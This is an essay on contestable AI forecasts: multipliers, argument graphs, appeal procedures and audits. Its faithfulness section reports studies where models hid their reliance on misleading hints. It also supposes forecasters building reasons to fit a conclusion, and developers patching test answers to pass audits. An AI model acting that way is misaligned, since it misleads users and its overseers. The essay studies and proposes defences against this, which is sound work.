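AuditForecast's model chooses those multipliers by judgement after reading the evidence, without counting past cases. In principle, a debt multiplier of 3 means that debts like these were three times as common among hospitals that later closed as among those that survived, perhaps 30% against 10%. An auditor with enough old accounts could check that ratio. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a related system in which a model rates how typical each piece of evidence would be under each outcome, and calls the ratings "likelihood surrogates" rather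 than likelihoods.

Cao and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's multipliers on share-price questions by having a language model reconstruct what happened to the price after each forecast. This judge rated 73% of the factors as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. Those of the wrong size were more often too strong than too weak. This evidence is rough, because a surprise can make a sensible multiplier look wrong, and the judge was also a language model. By contrast, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a study in which the researchers thought that models changed their probabilities too little in response to news.

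A reviewer should therefore ask for a range. If the debt multiplier could reasonably be anywhere from 2 to 4 and the departures multiplier from 1 to 2.5, the hospital's forecast could be anywhere from 33% to 71%. Lenders who see that range have less reason to treat 50% as a cutoff.

An AI forecaster can also leave relevant factors out of its list. In April 2026, news about a ceasefire with Iran helped push up share prices. AuditForecast listed that news as a factor in only about half of its forecasts for one day, though the model's search summaries had often mentioned it. Such an omission would be hard to notice in an ordinary prose forecast. With a list of factors, a hospital could ask why a state grant counted in a neighbouring hospital's favour but not in its own, and a nurse could ask why the list omits a surgeon's resignation.

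The forecaster should list the effect of publication separately from the evidence. If the lenders would otherwise have renewed, publishing a forecast of 95% would raise the odds of closure from 0.11 to 19, a multiplier of 171. That multiplier isn't a likelihood ratio, because the forecast is a cause of the closure and not evidence for it. But an entry such as "lenders will read this and leave: × 171" would show readers that the 95% depends on the forecast's own effect on lenders, and not only on the hospital's finances.

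### Forecasts built from arguments

A multiplier reduces each factor to one number, so a dispute about why the nurses left has to happen outside the forecast. Argument-based methods make the dispute part of the forecast. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) describes an early version for groups of people or AI agents. In its example, someone cites a poll and proposes a 75% chance that the Tokyo Olympics will not go ahead in 2020. Others add arguments that 75% is too high or too low, then arguments for and against those arguments.

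Each participant votes on the supporting and opposing arguments, and the system turns their votes into a confidence score between −1 and 1. A score of −0.5 implies that the participant thinks a proposed forecast of 75% is too high, and lets them lower it by up to half, to 37.5%. The participant chooses the number within that limit, but the system blocks any forecast below 37.5% or above 75% until they change the forecast, change a vote or add an argument.

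Irwin and colleagues tested this by replaying four past forecasting debates with simulated votes. The system classified 82% of the forecasts as irrational and moved each of these to the nearest permitted figure. They report that the Brier score improved by 33% on average, but their overall scores differ by only 6% (0.204 with the method and 0.217 without), and accuracy fell in one of the four debates. This is weak evidence that arguing in this way improves accuracy.

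Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, present a newer system, ArgEval, in which a language model writes the arguments and scores them, and a fixed formula computes the result. For the invented hospital, a small graph of arguments might look like this, with the starting scores in brackets:

- The hospital will close within two years (0.5)
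  - For: its debts have grown (0.6)
  - For: staff are leaving (0.4)
    - Against: most of those who left were retiring (0.5)
  - Against: the state has budgeted a rescue grant (0.5)

The formula works upwards from the bottom. Arguments on the same side, with strengths $v_1$ to $v_n$, have a combined strength of

$$1 - (1 - v_1)(1 - v_2)\cdots(1 - v_n)$$

Let b be a claim's starting score, s the combined strength of the arguments for it and a the combined strength of the arguments against it. The claim's final strength is b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is larger and b − b(a − s) if a is larger. The point about retirement therefore halves the strength of "staff are leaving", from 0.4 to 0.2. The two arguments for closure then have a combined strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, while the argument from the grant, which counts against closure, has a strength of 0.5. The claim that the hospital will close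 has a final strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.59. Without the point about retirement, it would have been 0.63.

The hospital can see exactly how its argument affected the score, but 0.59 measures how well a claim holds up against the arguments about it, not how probable it is. The formula doesn't ensure that 59% of such hospitals close, so comparing the score with the lenders' 50% would be a mistake unless someone had first checked such scores against outcomes. Likelihood ratios are better for disputes about a published probability, though an argument graph could help settle what one of the ratios should be.

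Corrections in ArgEval also carry over to other cases. It writes general arguments once, from policy documents, then applies each one to the cases that meet its conditions. Dejl and colleagues tested it on nine treatments for a brain tumour, using 360 invented patients. In one version, correcting the recommendations for a single patient raised the share of correct scores across the whole set from 80% to 88%. Likewise, if one hospital established that retirements aren't a sign of distress, the correction would protect every other hospital, including those that never hear about their forecasts.

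A bad correction would spread just as widely, so a reviewer should test any general change on past cases before accepting it. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from a correction to one patient's case in a test about treatment, not forecasting. The match rate ranged from 44% to 88% depending on the system's settings.

### What a good written rationale is worth

Most forecasts will still be explained in ordinary prose, so reviewers need to know how much they can infer from its quality. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts with written rationales, all made by humans in a geopolitical tournament held between 2011 and 2015. A language model scored each rationale for 60 patterns, such as statistical reasoning, confirmation bias and extreme confidence, and a statistical procedure combined these scores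 into a single quality score.

The quality score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. The correlation is lower for individual forecasts partly because of luck. A sound forecast of 10% looks bad whenever the event happens, and averaging over many forecasts removes much of that luck. Rationale quality is therefore useful to an auditor who has hundreds of a forecaster's rationales, but not very useful to a hospital that has one.

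For individual forecasts, accuracy improved sharply with rationale quality within the worst third of rationales, but hardly at all above that. So reviewers have good reason to look again at a forecast with a poor rationale, but little reason to dismiss a complaint because the rationale is good.

Human judges tended to rate longer rationales more highly (the correlation between ratings and a measure of length was 0.62), although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts. Reviewers of AI forecasts should be especially careful not to be swayed by length, because a language model can write ten pages as easily as one, whereas half of the tournament's rationales were no longer than 35 words.

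### When the stated reasoning isn't the real reasoning

The main objection to asking an AI forecaster for reasons is that its stated reasons may not be what produced the forecast. It might write that the hospital's debts were decisive when it was reacting to an alarming headline.

Researchers often test for this by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) defines a model's faithfulness rate as the share of hint-influenced answers in which the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. A model's reasoning before it answers can also differ from the explanation it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced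 answers from 12 models and found that the two diverged in 55% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 20% to 95%.

These tests use exam questions and hints designed to mislead, so the rates may not apply to forecasts. Other evidence suggests that explanations contain real information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models predicted how another model would answer altered versions of a question. They often expected the other model's answer to change when it didn't, and reading that model's explanation roughly halved this error.

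Better models may still give reasons that don't reflect how they reached a forecast. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying changes to a text that would change their own decisions, but that one prompting method made explanations look more human while making them less faithful. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) cites research in which more capable models didn't reliably give more faithful explanations. A reviewer should therefore test a stated reason before relying on it.

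The objection only partly applies to AuditForecast and ArgEval, because both calculate their results from the numbers they state. If the hospital's forecast is calculated as odds of 0.25 × 3 × 2, there is no hidden step between those numbers and 60%. But the model also produced the 3 and the 2, and it might have arrived at 60% first and then generated multipliers to match. This is a particular risk with AuditForecast, because one model writes the base probability, the factors and the multipliers in a single report.

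Other designs make working backwards harder. ArgEval scores its general arguments before it receives the case, so it can't adjust them to get a particular result for one hospital. A model still decides which facts about the hospital to extract, though. *Hearsay or Fact?* describes LEAP, in which a model judges each piece of evidence separately and a fixed calculation combines the judgements. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also hides the current probability from the model while it judges new evidence. None of these designs can show why a model gave a piece of evidence the score it did.

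Even multipliers that a model chose to fit its conclusion are useful to a challenger, because the forecaster is committed to them. If the hospital successfully challenges the staff-departures factor, the figure has to fall to 43%, whatever originally produced the 60%. This works only if the forecaster can't replace that factor with another, such as a "weak local economy" with a multiplier of 2, which would return the figure to 60%. A forecaster that wants to add a factor should have to publish and defend a new forecast, as with the courts' rule on reasons given at the time.

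A reviewer can also test which evidence the forecast depended on. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes such a test on 354 questions. The researchers remove one news article at a time, have the model forecast again several times, and compare the change in probability with the change in reasoning. If removing an article moves the forecast by more than five percentage points but barely changes the reasoning, the article had an influence that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

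The hospital's reviewer could remove the reports of staff departures and run the forecaster several more times. According to the stated multipliers, the forecast should fall to about 43%. If it averages 58% instead, the departures contributed little to the original forecast, and the forecaster has to explain what did. The reviewer would need to remove every report of the departures, since deleting one of ten similar articles might change nothing even if the departures were decisive.

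### Explanations and trade secrets

A forecaster might refuse to disclose its factors and multipliers by claiming they are trade secrets. The CJEU (2025) considered a similar refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A customer couldn't get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and asked for the logic behind the result. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian court found that the company had infringed the GDPR because it had neither provided "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor properly explained why it couldn't. The court enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the company had to do.

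Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA ruling had left that question open. The CJEU answered that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company need not disclose the algorithm, and private court proceedings are used where trade secrets prevent an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law that generally denied people a right of access if it would endanger a trade secret. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* treats that law as incompatible with EU law after the ruling.

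A base probability with a list of factors and multipliers would fit this standard well, because it describes how the forecaster reached its figure without revealing the underlying model or its instructions. Since the standard covers what the company "actually" applied, a plausible rationale that played no part in producing the result would not meet it.

Like Article 22, this right covers only personal data, so the invented hospital couldn't rely on it. A voluntary procedure or a banking regulator could extend the same standard to hospitals, but either would have to be careful with private proceedings. A judge who read the forecaster's file without hearing from the hospital would see "staff departures: × 2" and couldn't know that most of those nurses had retired. The forecaster may have good reasons to keep its model and search methods secret, but the hospital has to see the list of factors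 because it may be the only party that knows which are wrong.

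## Running an appeal while the forecast is still having its effect

Suppose the invented hospital has seen the factors behind its 60% forecast and can prove that most of the nurses who left had retired, which should lower the figure to 43%. Lenders can react to a forecast within days, but an appeal usually takes months, so the hospital may lose its loans before its appeal succeeds.

A simple model shows how quickly an appeal loses its value. Suppose that half of the money lenders are going to withdraw goes in the first h days, half of the rest in the next h days, and so on. A review that takes t days can then affect only this share of it:

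$$2^{-t/h}$$

In the table below, h is ten days for the lenders and 90 for the nurses, who have to find other jobs before they leave. Both values are guesses, but the two longest review times are real. American agencies now have 120 days to answer a request to correct something they published, and a drug company that appealed to NICE in July 2025 waited 194 days for its hearing.

| Length of review | Withdrawals still to come | Resignations still to come |
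|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 87% | 98% |
| 14 days | 38% | 90% |
| 120 days | 0.02% | 40% |
| 194 days | almost none | 22% |

The resignations column is probably too optimistic, since nurses will leave faster once the lenders have gone. But a review that finishes too late to save the loans might still help the nurses, or other hospitals that the forecaster judges in the same way.

Three existing procedures deal with disputed assessments at different points.

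| | American federal agencies | EU credit ratings | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a challenge starts | After publication | Before publication | After the final draft, before the final guidance |
| Time allowed | 120 days for the first answer | At least one full working day to object | Two weeks to appeal, then months to a hearing |
| Grounds | The information falls below quality standards | Factual error | Unfair procedure, excess of powers or an unreasonable conclusion |
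| Who decides | The agency | The rating agency | A panel, mostly from outside NICE |

### Correction requests to American agencies

If an agency refuses a request for correction under the Information Quality Act, the requester can ask it to reconsider. The challenge normally ends there because courts don't enforce the Act.

In *Information Quality Act*, the Government Accountability Office (2015), which audits the federal government for Congress, counted 87 correction requests on agencies' websites for fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Agencies fully corrected the information in 11 cases, partially corrected it in 15, refused in 59 and had not yet decided two. Partial corrections usually clarified the wording without changing the underlying data. Requesters asked for reconsideration 19 times, and by November 2015 none of those appeals had produced a correction, though two were still undecided.

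About 30% of requesters got something from their first request and nobody got anything from an appeal, so a second look by the same agency seems to have added very little. These figures don't prove that the agencies were wrong, because some requests were weak and agencies sent 15 of the 59 requests they refused to another procedure, such as public comment on a proposed rule.

Response times varied widely. In December 2010 a man told the patent office that its database showed some patent images under the wrong number, and the office fixed them in two weeks. In June 2010 a trade association questioned the data behind advertisements about lead poisoning in children, and it waited more than 18 months for two agencies to say they would change nothing. Anyone can check a patent number against a document, but a dispute about what data mean needs an expert and gives an agency more reason to delay.

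Vought (2019), in *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, tried to tighten the procedure. As acting head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies, he complained that they often extended their own deadlines and took a year or more. He set the 120-day limit, which an agency may exceed only if the requester agrees, and told agencies to answer each argument about data quality. Only people who had not worked on the first answer, and who were senior enough to disagree with their colleagues, could now decide the appeal. He also told agencies to show OMB their draft answers before sending them, which gave a political office a chance to influence technical findings. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *White House Moves to Strengthen Information Quality Act*, critics immediately called the memo an attempt to restrict the use of science.

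Critics have long accused industry of using the Act to delay regulation. Their best-known example is the weedkiller atrazine. In 2002 an industry-backed group and a corn growers' association used the Act to object to an EPA assessment that cited studies of hormone damage in frogs. In 2003 the EPA let farmers go on using atrazine, though it might have done so without the objection.

The figures can't settle this argument. Trade associations and advocacy organisations filed 50 of the 87 requests, but GAO counts them together, so groups representing oil and gas producers fall into the same category as groups representing cyclists. One campaign group, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, filed six requests. Private citizens filed 16 and businesses 13. About 17 requests a year are too few to slow the whole government, but a single request could still delay a rule. GAO warned that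 handling a request under the Act could affect whether and when an agency starts to write a rule. The Office of Management and Budget has since published two decades of data in *Information Quality Act of 2000*, but it cautions readers against drawing conclusions about trends.

The procedure has changed little since, but its political setting has. The Department of Justice's *New Executive Order on "Gold Standard Science"* (2025) describes a May 2025 order by President Trump that requires agencies to publish certain scientific information. The order also makes a senior appointee in each agency responsible for handling alleged breaches, so the person who decides on a correction may owe their job to the politicians who want it. Gehrke and Pacenza argue in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression* (2026) that agencies have used the order to justify removing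 scientific information from public view. Both work for a group that monitors and opposes such removals, but the risk they describe is general, since anyone who controls corrections can use them to suppress a warning.

The *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), would require agencies to rewrite their guidelines and keep the correction procedure open for influential information. congress.wiki dates the bill's last progress to 25 February 2026.

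### A day's notice before a credit rating

EU law requires a credit-rating agency to tell a company or government its rating, and the main reasons for it, before publication, so that the subject can point out factual errors. The minimum notice was 12 hours when the rule began in 2009 and has been a full working day since 2013. An unpublished rating counts as inside information, so trading on it is illegal.

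In 2011, the American government had only a few hours to challenge a downgrade of its credit rating. On Friday 5 August, Standard & Poor's (S&P) told the Treasury that it was about to lower the rating from AAA, the highest grade, to AA+. Treasury officials found that S&P had started from the wrong projection of government spending, and so had overstated deficits over the next ten years by about $2 trillion. S&P accepted the correction, which reduced its forecast of net government debt in 2021 from 93% of GDP to 85%, but still announced the downgrade that evening.

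John Bellows, a Treasury official, complained the next day that S&P had kept its conclusion and removed the economic argument for it. S&P replied that it looked mainly three to five years ahead, where the mistake made little difference (debt of 79% of GDP in 2015 instead of 81%), and that political deadlock worried it more. The defence is reasonable, since Congress had just spent weeks arguing over whether to let the government borrow enough to pay its bills. But S&P had to decide within hours whether its own mistake mattered, when it already had a decision ready to announce. Nobody outside S&P can tell whether it would have made the same decision had it used the right projection from the start.

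An AI forecaster can largely avoid this problem by correcting the error and rerunning the forecast without giving the model its earlier answer.

Few people would have predicted that the downgrade would also lower the government's borrowing costs. On the following Monday American shares fell by more than 6%, and frightened investors bought government bonds. A small hospital can't expect its lenders to respond to bad news by lending it more.

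### NICE's appeal panel and lecanemab

NICE lets companies and patient groups appeal before its guidance becomes final. In June 2025 it rejected lecanemab, a drug that slows early Alzheimer's disease, for the third time, saying the benefits were too small to justify the cost. Registered stakeholders had until 3 July to appeal.

Much of the dispute was over the price of an infusion. Eisai (2025), the drug's maker, estimated £139–149, while NHS England estimated £432. At 26 infusions a year, the difference comes to about £7,500 per patient. After its second meeting, NICE's committee said it couldn't settle on a figure. Eisai repeatedly asked how NHS England had reached its estimate before it received a document on 8 May 2025, four working days before the third meeting. Eisai sent preliminary comments the day before the meeting, but the committee's papers didn't include them. The committee then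 adopted NHS England's estimate of £432.

NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) gives the appeal panel's decision. The panel's five members included a non-executive director of NICE, an industry representative, a health service representative and a lay member, and the public could watch the hearing online. NICE's staff argued that the document only explained an estimate that Eisai already knew. The panel disagreed because the committee was undecided before it saw the document and chose a figure afterwards. The staff also argued that lecanemab would have cost too much on either side's figure, but the panel still upheld the complaint because Eisai should have had time to respond fully to such influential data. The panel also found that NICE had unreasonably relied on a questionnaire that understated the effect of Alzheimer's on carers. It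 dismissed Eisai's other complaints.

Like the courts, the panel sent the matter back without deciding it. Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026) reported the outcome on 20 March, nine months after the rejection. NICE then asked for comments on the infusion document, and the committee met again on 8 July 2026. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026) reported at the end of July that Eisai was negotiating with NHS England and that nobody had set a deadline. By then, according to NICE, Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions as the basis for the talks.

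It is therefore hard to say what Eisai gained from the appeal beyond a fairer hearing. NICE had also announced in March that it would raise the limits on the cost it accepts for a given benefit. One manufacturer's spokesperson, quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer's treatments donanemab and lecanemab*, expected the committee to apply the new limits. If the NHS eventually buys lecanemab, the price and the new limits may have mattered more than the appeal.

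While Eisai's appeal ran, patients still had no routine access to the drug, just as before NICE rejected it. If the drug is worth having, the delay harmed them, and some will have become too ill to qualify. The invented hospital would face a different problem, because a published forecast keeps influencing lenders throughout the appeal.

### A timetable for an AI forecaster

An AI forecaster could combine parts of these procedures by giving a day's notice before publication, checking for factual errors within two days of a complaint, and having an independent panel decide within two weeks. Each later stage would handle complaints that the previous one was too quick or too narrow to settle.

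Notice is the only stage that can prevent all of the harm, and a nurse loses almost nothing if a two-year forecast comes out a day late. The main danger is a leak. If one of the hospital's six lenders hears about the 60% forecast early, it has a strong reason to withdraw its money before the other five do, so a leak could hurt the hospital even more than publication.

The forecaster can reduce this danger by sending the hospital the facts it relied on without the forecast probability. The hospital can see that the forecaster missed a renewed loan without knowing whether the forecast is 40% or 60%. The hospital would have to check every fact, since it couldn't tell which mattered. The forecaster would also have to send such notices to hospitals with reassuring forecasts, or lenders would learn to treat a notice as a warning.

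Notice also gives the subject's lawyers time to threaten the forecaster, as lawyers threatened Edmit. The forecaster could limit replies to factual errors and publish every reply with any resulting change. Lawyers may be more careful about demanding silence if they know that applicants will read their letters. Nurses and patients won't get any notice, because telling 300 nurses about a forecast amounts to publishing it, so they have to rely on the later stages.

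The two-day check should cover errors that someone can prove with a document, like the mislabelled patent. The forecaster can do this check itself, since the question has a clear answer. Disputes over judgement should go to the panel. NICE's panel had one member from inside the organisation, which seems harmless if the others can outvote them. Two weeks is a tight deadline, but the panel would only have to decide whether the forecaster should explain or redo its forecast. In the model above, lenders would make 62% of their eventual withdrawals in those two weeks.

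The forecaster could suspend its forecast until the panel decides, but if it did so after every complaint, any hospital with a loan due soon would have a reason to complain. Courts deciding whether to issue urgent orders consider, among other things, whether the challenger is likely to win and whether the harm would be irreparable. A similar test would work here. The forecaster would suspend its forecast only if the hospital had good evidence of an error large enough to change what lenders do, and if the loans were due before the panel could decide.

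Slowing down the lenders might work better than speeding up the panel. If they had all agreed to wait 14 days before acting on a new forecast, the panel could finish before any money left. One lender that broke the agreement would probably start a rush, so the wait would have to be written into the loan contracts or imposed by a banking regulator. The lenders would also be taking a risk, because if the hospital is failing anyway, it may use those two weeks to spend money they could have recovered.

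A forecaster that updates its figures every day may have replaced Monday's 60% with 58% by the time the panel considers it, and declared the complaint out of date. The challenge should therefore apply to the disputed fact or factor, and carry over to every later forecast that uses it.

### Keeping out tactical challenges

Someone who expects to lose an appeal may still bring it, because the appeal delays a warning or casts doubt on it. With AI, a hospital could produce 200 objections in an afternoon, and so could a rival that wanted to keep a reassuring forecast from being published. Charging a fee to appeal would deter nurses more than hospitals.

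NICE screens appeals before they reach a panel, and the lecanemab case shows how screening can go wrong. Mark Chakravarty, the director responsible, wrote on 10 July 2025 that he was inclined to reject the complaint about the late infusion document because the committee had to work quickly and Eisai had managed to respond. Eisai (2025) answered two weeks later that a partial response didn't show it had been given enough time. The complaint went forward and became one of only two that succeeded, but the panel would never have heard it if Chakravarty's initial view had been final.

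His reasons concerned whether the complaint was right, which was for the panel to decide. A screener should ask only whether the figure would change noticeably if the complaint were true, so the complaint about retired nurses passes and one about a misspelt name fails. NICE's panel reasoned similarly about a genetic test that patients need before they can take lecanemab. NHS England priced the test at £250 and Eisai at £41.10, but the panel dismissed the complaint because the difference had very little effect on the overall result. A challenger should also get one chance to reply before a screener rejects a complaint, though for a forecast the reply has to come within hours, not the two weeks that Eisai took.

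Other rules can make tactical challenges less rewarding. One could require a challenger to raise all its known objections at once, in public. A complaint should not suspend the forecast or add a warning label to it until someone has looked at the evidence.

These rules still allow complaints that are true but selective, so the panel should hear other affected parties' objections in the same appeal. Suppose a nurse reports that a surgeon has resigned, which should multiply the odds of closure by 1.5. Correcting the error about the retired nurses reduces the odds to 0.75, but the resignation raises them to 1.125, a probability of 53%. The forecast would still be above the lenders' threshold, even though the hospital was right about the error.

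### What a correction does after the lenders have left

Suppose the forecaster admits the error about the nurses and replaces 60% with 43%, but the lenders have already withdrawn. The new figure would have been a better forecast at the start, but the nurses are asking how likely the hospital is to close now. For that, 43% is far too low, because without loans the hospital has a 95% chance of closing.

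The correction might bring the lenders back. If they all act together and return with probability r, and if the delay has done no lasting damage, the chance of closure after the correction is

$$0.10r + 0.95(1-r) = 0.95 - 0.85r$$

If nobody returns, the chance stays at 95%. If there is a 20% chance that they return, it falls to 78%. The corrected figure of 43% would be accurate only if the chance of their returning were about 61%. A correction is also a performative forecast, so the forecaster has to consider its effects as carefully as those of the original. In practice, lenders who have since lent to others may have no money to bring back, and a hospital that has lost its nurses is no longer the safe one to which the 10% applied.

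On 10 November 2011, S&P mistakenly sent some subscribers a message suggesting that it had downgraded France. Within about two hours it blamed a technical error and confirmed France's AAA rating, but France's borrowing costs rose that day. S&P did downgrade France two months later, so investors would have been wrong to take the correction as a sign that the rating would last.

People may also go on using a figure after they have accepted that it was wrong. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert showed this in 1994 using a story about a warehouse fire. Readers first learnt that a cupboard had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the fire. Psychologists have found that a correction works better if it supplies an alternative explanation, so "most of the nurses who left had retired" would probably help the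 hospital more than "our previous figure was too high".

The forecaster should state separately what the original figure should have been and what the evidence supports now, and send both statements to everyone who received the original, including lenders who bought it privately. If the lenders could still return, the second statement is best given as a conditional forecast, for example 20% if they return this month and 95% if they don't. Each lender could then see how much depends on the others. A nurse would have no single figure to plan around, but she would know to watch whether the lenders return.

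While a dispute is undecided, the forecaster can attach a note to the forecast. American law already lets a person who disputes an entry in their credit report, and fails to get it changed, have a short statement of their side added to the file. The note could report the hospital's claim that most of the departing nurses had retired and that the figure would be 43% if so. Writing only "the hospital disputes this forecast" would achieve little, since lenders expect hospitals to dispute bad forecasts. But a detailed note could itself persuade the lenders to stay, which gives the hospital a reason to lie, so the forecaster should add one only after the two-day check has found some evidence for the claim.

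Withdrawing a forecast takes away a warning without replacing it. Lenders who have seen the 60% figure may assume that the hospital's lawyers forced its removal, and nurses who haven't seen it lose the chance to judge it. Withdrawal makes sense when the forecaster has no sound basis for any figure, for instance because it confused two hospitals with the same name. Even then, the forecaster should publish a notice explaining the withdrawal, so that nobody can use an appeal to remove a forecast quietly.

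Compensation is the remaining remedy for harm that no correction can undo, but a fair amount is difficult to calculate. If the lenders would have stayed after seeing a forecast of 43%, the error raised the chance of closure from 10% to 95%. For a hospital worth $20 million to its owners, a mistake about why some nurses left would then cost them an expected $17 million. A forecaster that published 90% when it should have published 70% would have made a larger error but owe nothing, because the lenders would have left either way.

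Liability on that scale would also discourage gloomy forecasts more than cheerful ones. A hospital with one large loss has a lawyer to pursue it, but nurses who trusted an optimistic figure each lose a little and probably won't sue. EU law limits claims against credit-rating agencies by requiring investors and rated bodies to show that the agency broke certain rules, deliberately or through gross negligence, and that the breach affected the rating. A similar rule could make a forecaster liable for skipping its notice or ignoring proof of the renewed loan, but not for an honest mistake it corrected within two days. The hospital would still have to overcome the causation argument that defeated UPS.

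## Carrying out an external audit of a forecaster

An external audit compares many forecasts with each other and with what happened afterwards. Unlike an appeal, which starts when someone notices a problem with one forecast, an audit can find patterns that are not visible in any single case and effects that nobody has complained about.

In 2012, for example, Wisconsin launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) for its public schools. It estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled them low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools look at high-risk students first, so it hoped its high-risk forecasts would be self-defeating. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 students who had received scores. The scores ranked them fairly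 well. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

However, the scores understated students' probability of graduating, especially for White students. Among students whose real graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of about 35% and non-White students about 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have helped White students before non-White students who were just as likely to drop out.

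No student could have found this out from her own score, and an appeal could have backfired. If a non-White student had proved that her score of 60% should have been 80%, the correction would have moved her further down the list for help.

### Who starts an audit, and who pays for it

A fixed schedule is the best basic trigger for an audit, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. They would also review major changes when they happen and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. For a forecaster, the yearly audit could cover every forecast whose outcome is now known, and a switch to a new language model could trigger an extra review.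 Automatic monitoring might detect that the average forecast for small rural hospitals had jumped from 20% to 35% overnight without any news to explain it.

Complaints should be able to trigger an audit too, but a count of complaints would be easy to manipulate, since AI can write hundreds. A better trigger would be a set number of errors that an appeal panel has confirmed, for example three in a year involving the same factor. The auditor should examine a random sample of forecasts as well as the disputed ones. Hospitals complain about gloomy forecasts, so an auditor who looked only at complaints would probably conclude that the forecaster was too gloomy.

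A regulator could order an audit if lenders suddenly stopped lending to many hospitals at once. The regulator should have to publish its reasons, because otherwise an official who dislikes a forecaster's warnings could harass it with repeated audits.

If the forecaster pays for the audit, which is the obvious arrangement, an auditor who depends on the forecaster for future work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can then become a formality, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They suggest looking at payment by insurers, customers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence about how well they work.

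Insurers and customers look like poor choices to pay for audits of performative forecasts, because neither has much reason to look for closures that the forecasts caused. An insurer cares about harm that its client might have to pay for, and a forecaster may rarely have to pay for a closure if courts reason as they did when UPS sought damages. Lenders who buy forecasts want them to be accurate, and a forecast of a 95% chance of closure is accurate even if it causes the invented hospital to close. Funding audits through a levy on forecasters and having a regulator choose the auditors avoids this problem, but would probably require a law.

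The cost of an audit could be a serious obstacle for small forecasters. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that even their most basic audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000–600,000, while the system that won the Metaculus Cup cost a couple of thousand dollars to build. Auditing forecasts should cost less, because much of the work is comparing stored figures with outcomes. Still, it makes sense to require full audits only of forecasters that lenders or similar bodies routinely rely on.

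Independence also requires rules about the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and make people wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. They would also stop audit firms from depending heavily on one client. Other industries often cap a single client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, but that might be too strict with so few AI companies to audit. An auditor of forecasts also shouldn't trade on forecasts it sees before publication or sell forecasts of its own.

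### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that the quality of an audit depends on the auditor's access. It distinguishes four kinds of access, which would give an auditor of the invented hospital's forecaster different information.

| Access | What the auditor could do | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
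| Black-box: queries alone | Ask about pairs of hospitals that differ in one respect | Why the figures differ and who receives them |
| Grey-box: some internals | See how likely the model was to give a different answer | Most of how the model works |
| White-box: all internals | Examine or retrain the model to look for hidden tendencies | How the company decides what to publish |
| Outside-the-box: documents, data and other background | Find out who saw a forecast first and why the company published it | How the model would handle new cases |

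An auditor can't try every possible query, so rare failures are easy to miss. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit, but notes that they are easy to repeat and show what the system does, whereas a company's documents may describe what it is supposed to do.

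Queries are less informative when a forecaster searches the web. If an auditor asks for the chance that a hospital would close in 2025, the forecaster may find a news story about the closure. The auditor therefore needs to run the old version of the system on the evidence it had at the time.

Full access to the internals may be impossible, since many AI forecasters are small companies that use another company's language model. A start-up that rents a model from OpenAI can't show an auditor the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But access to documents and staff is probably more useful for judging performative forecasts. An employee may remember a meeting about how lenders would react to a 60% figure, which an auditor couldn't learn about by querying the model.

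Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance according to the auditor's access and effort. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and relies on queries, some private documents and interviews with key staff. It can catch obvious failures, but otherwise relies largely on the company's own claims. A second-level audit takes months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and includes partial access to the internals and interviews across the company. It can detect sloppiness and selective use of favourable results, but not determined deception. The two highest levels aim to detect deception, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought neither was yet feasible.

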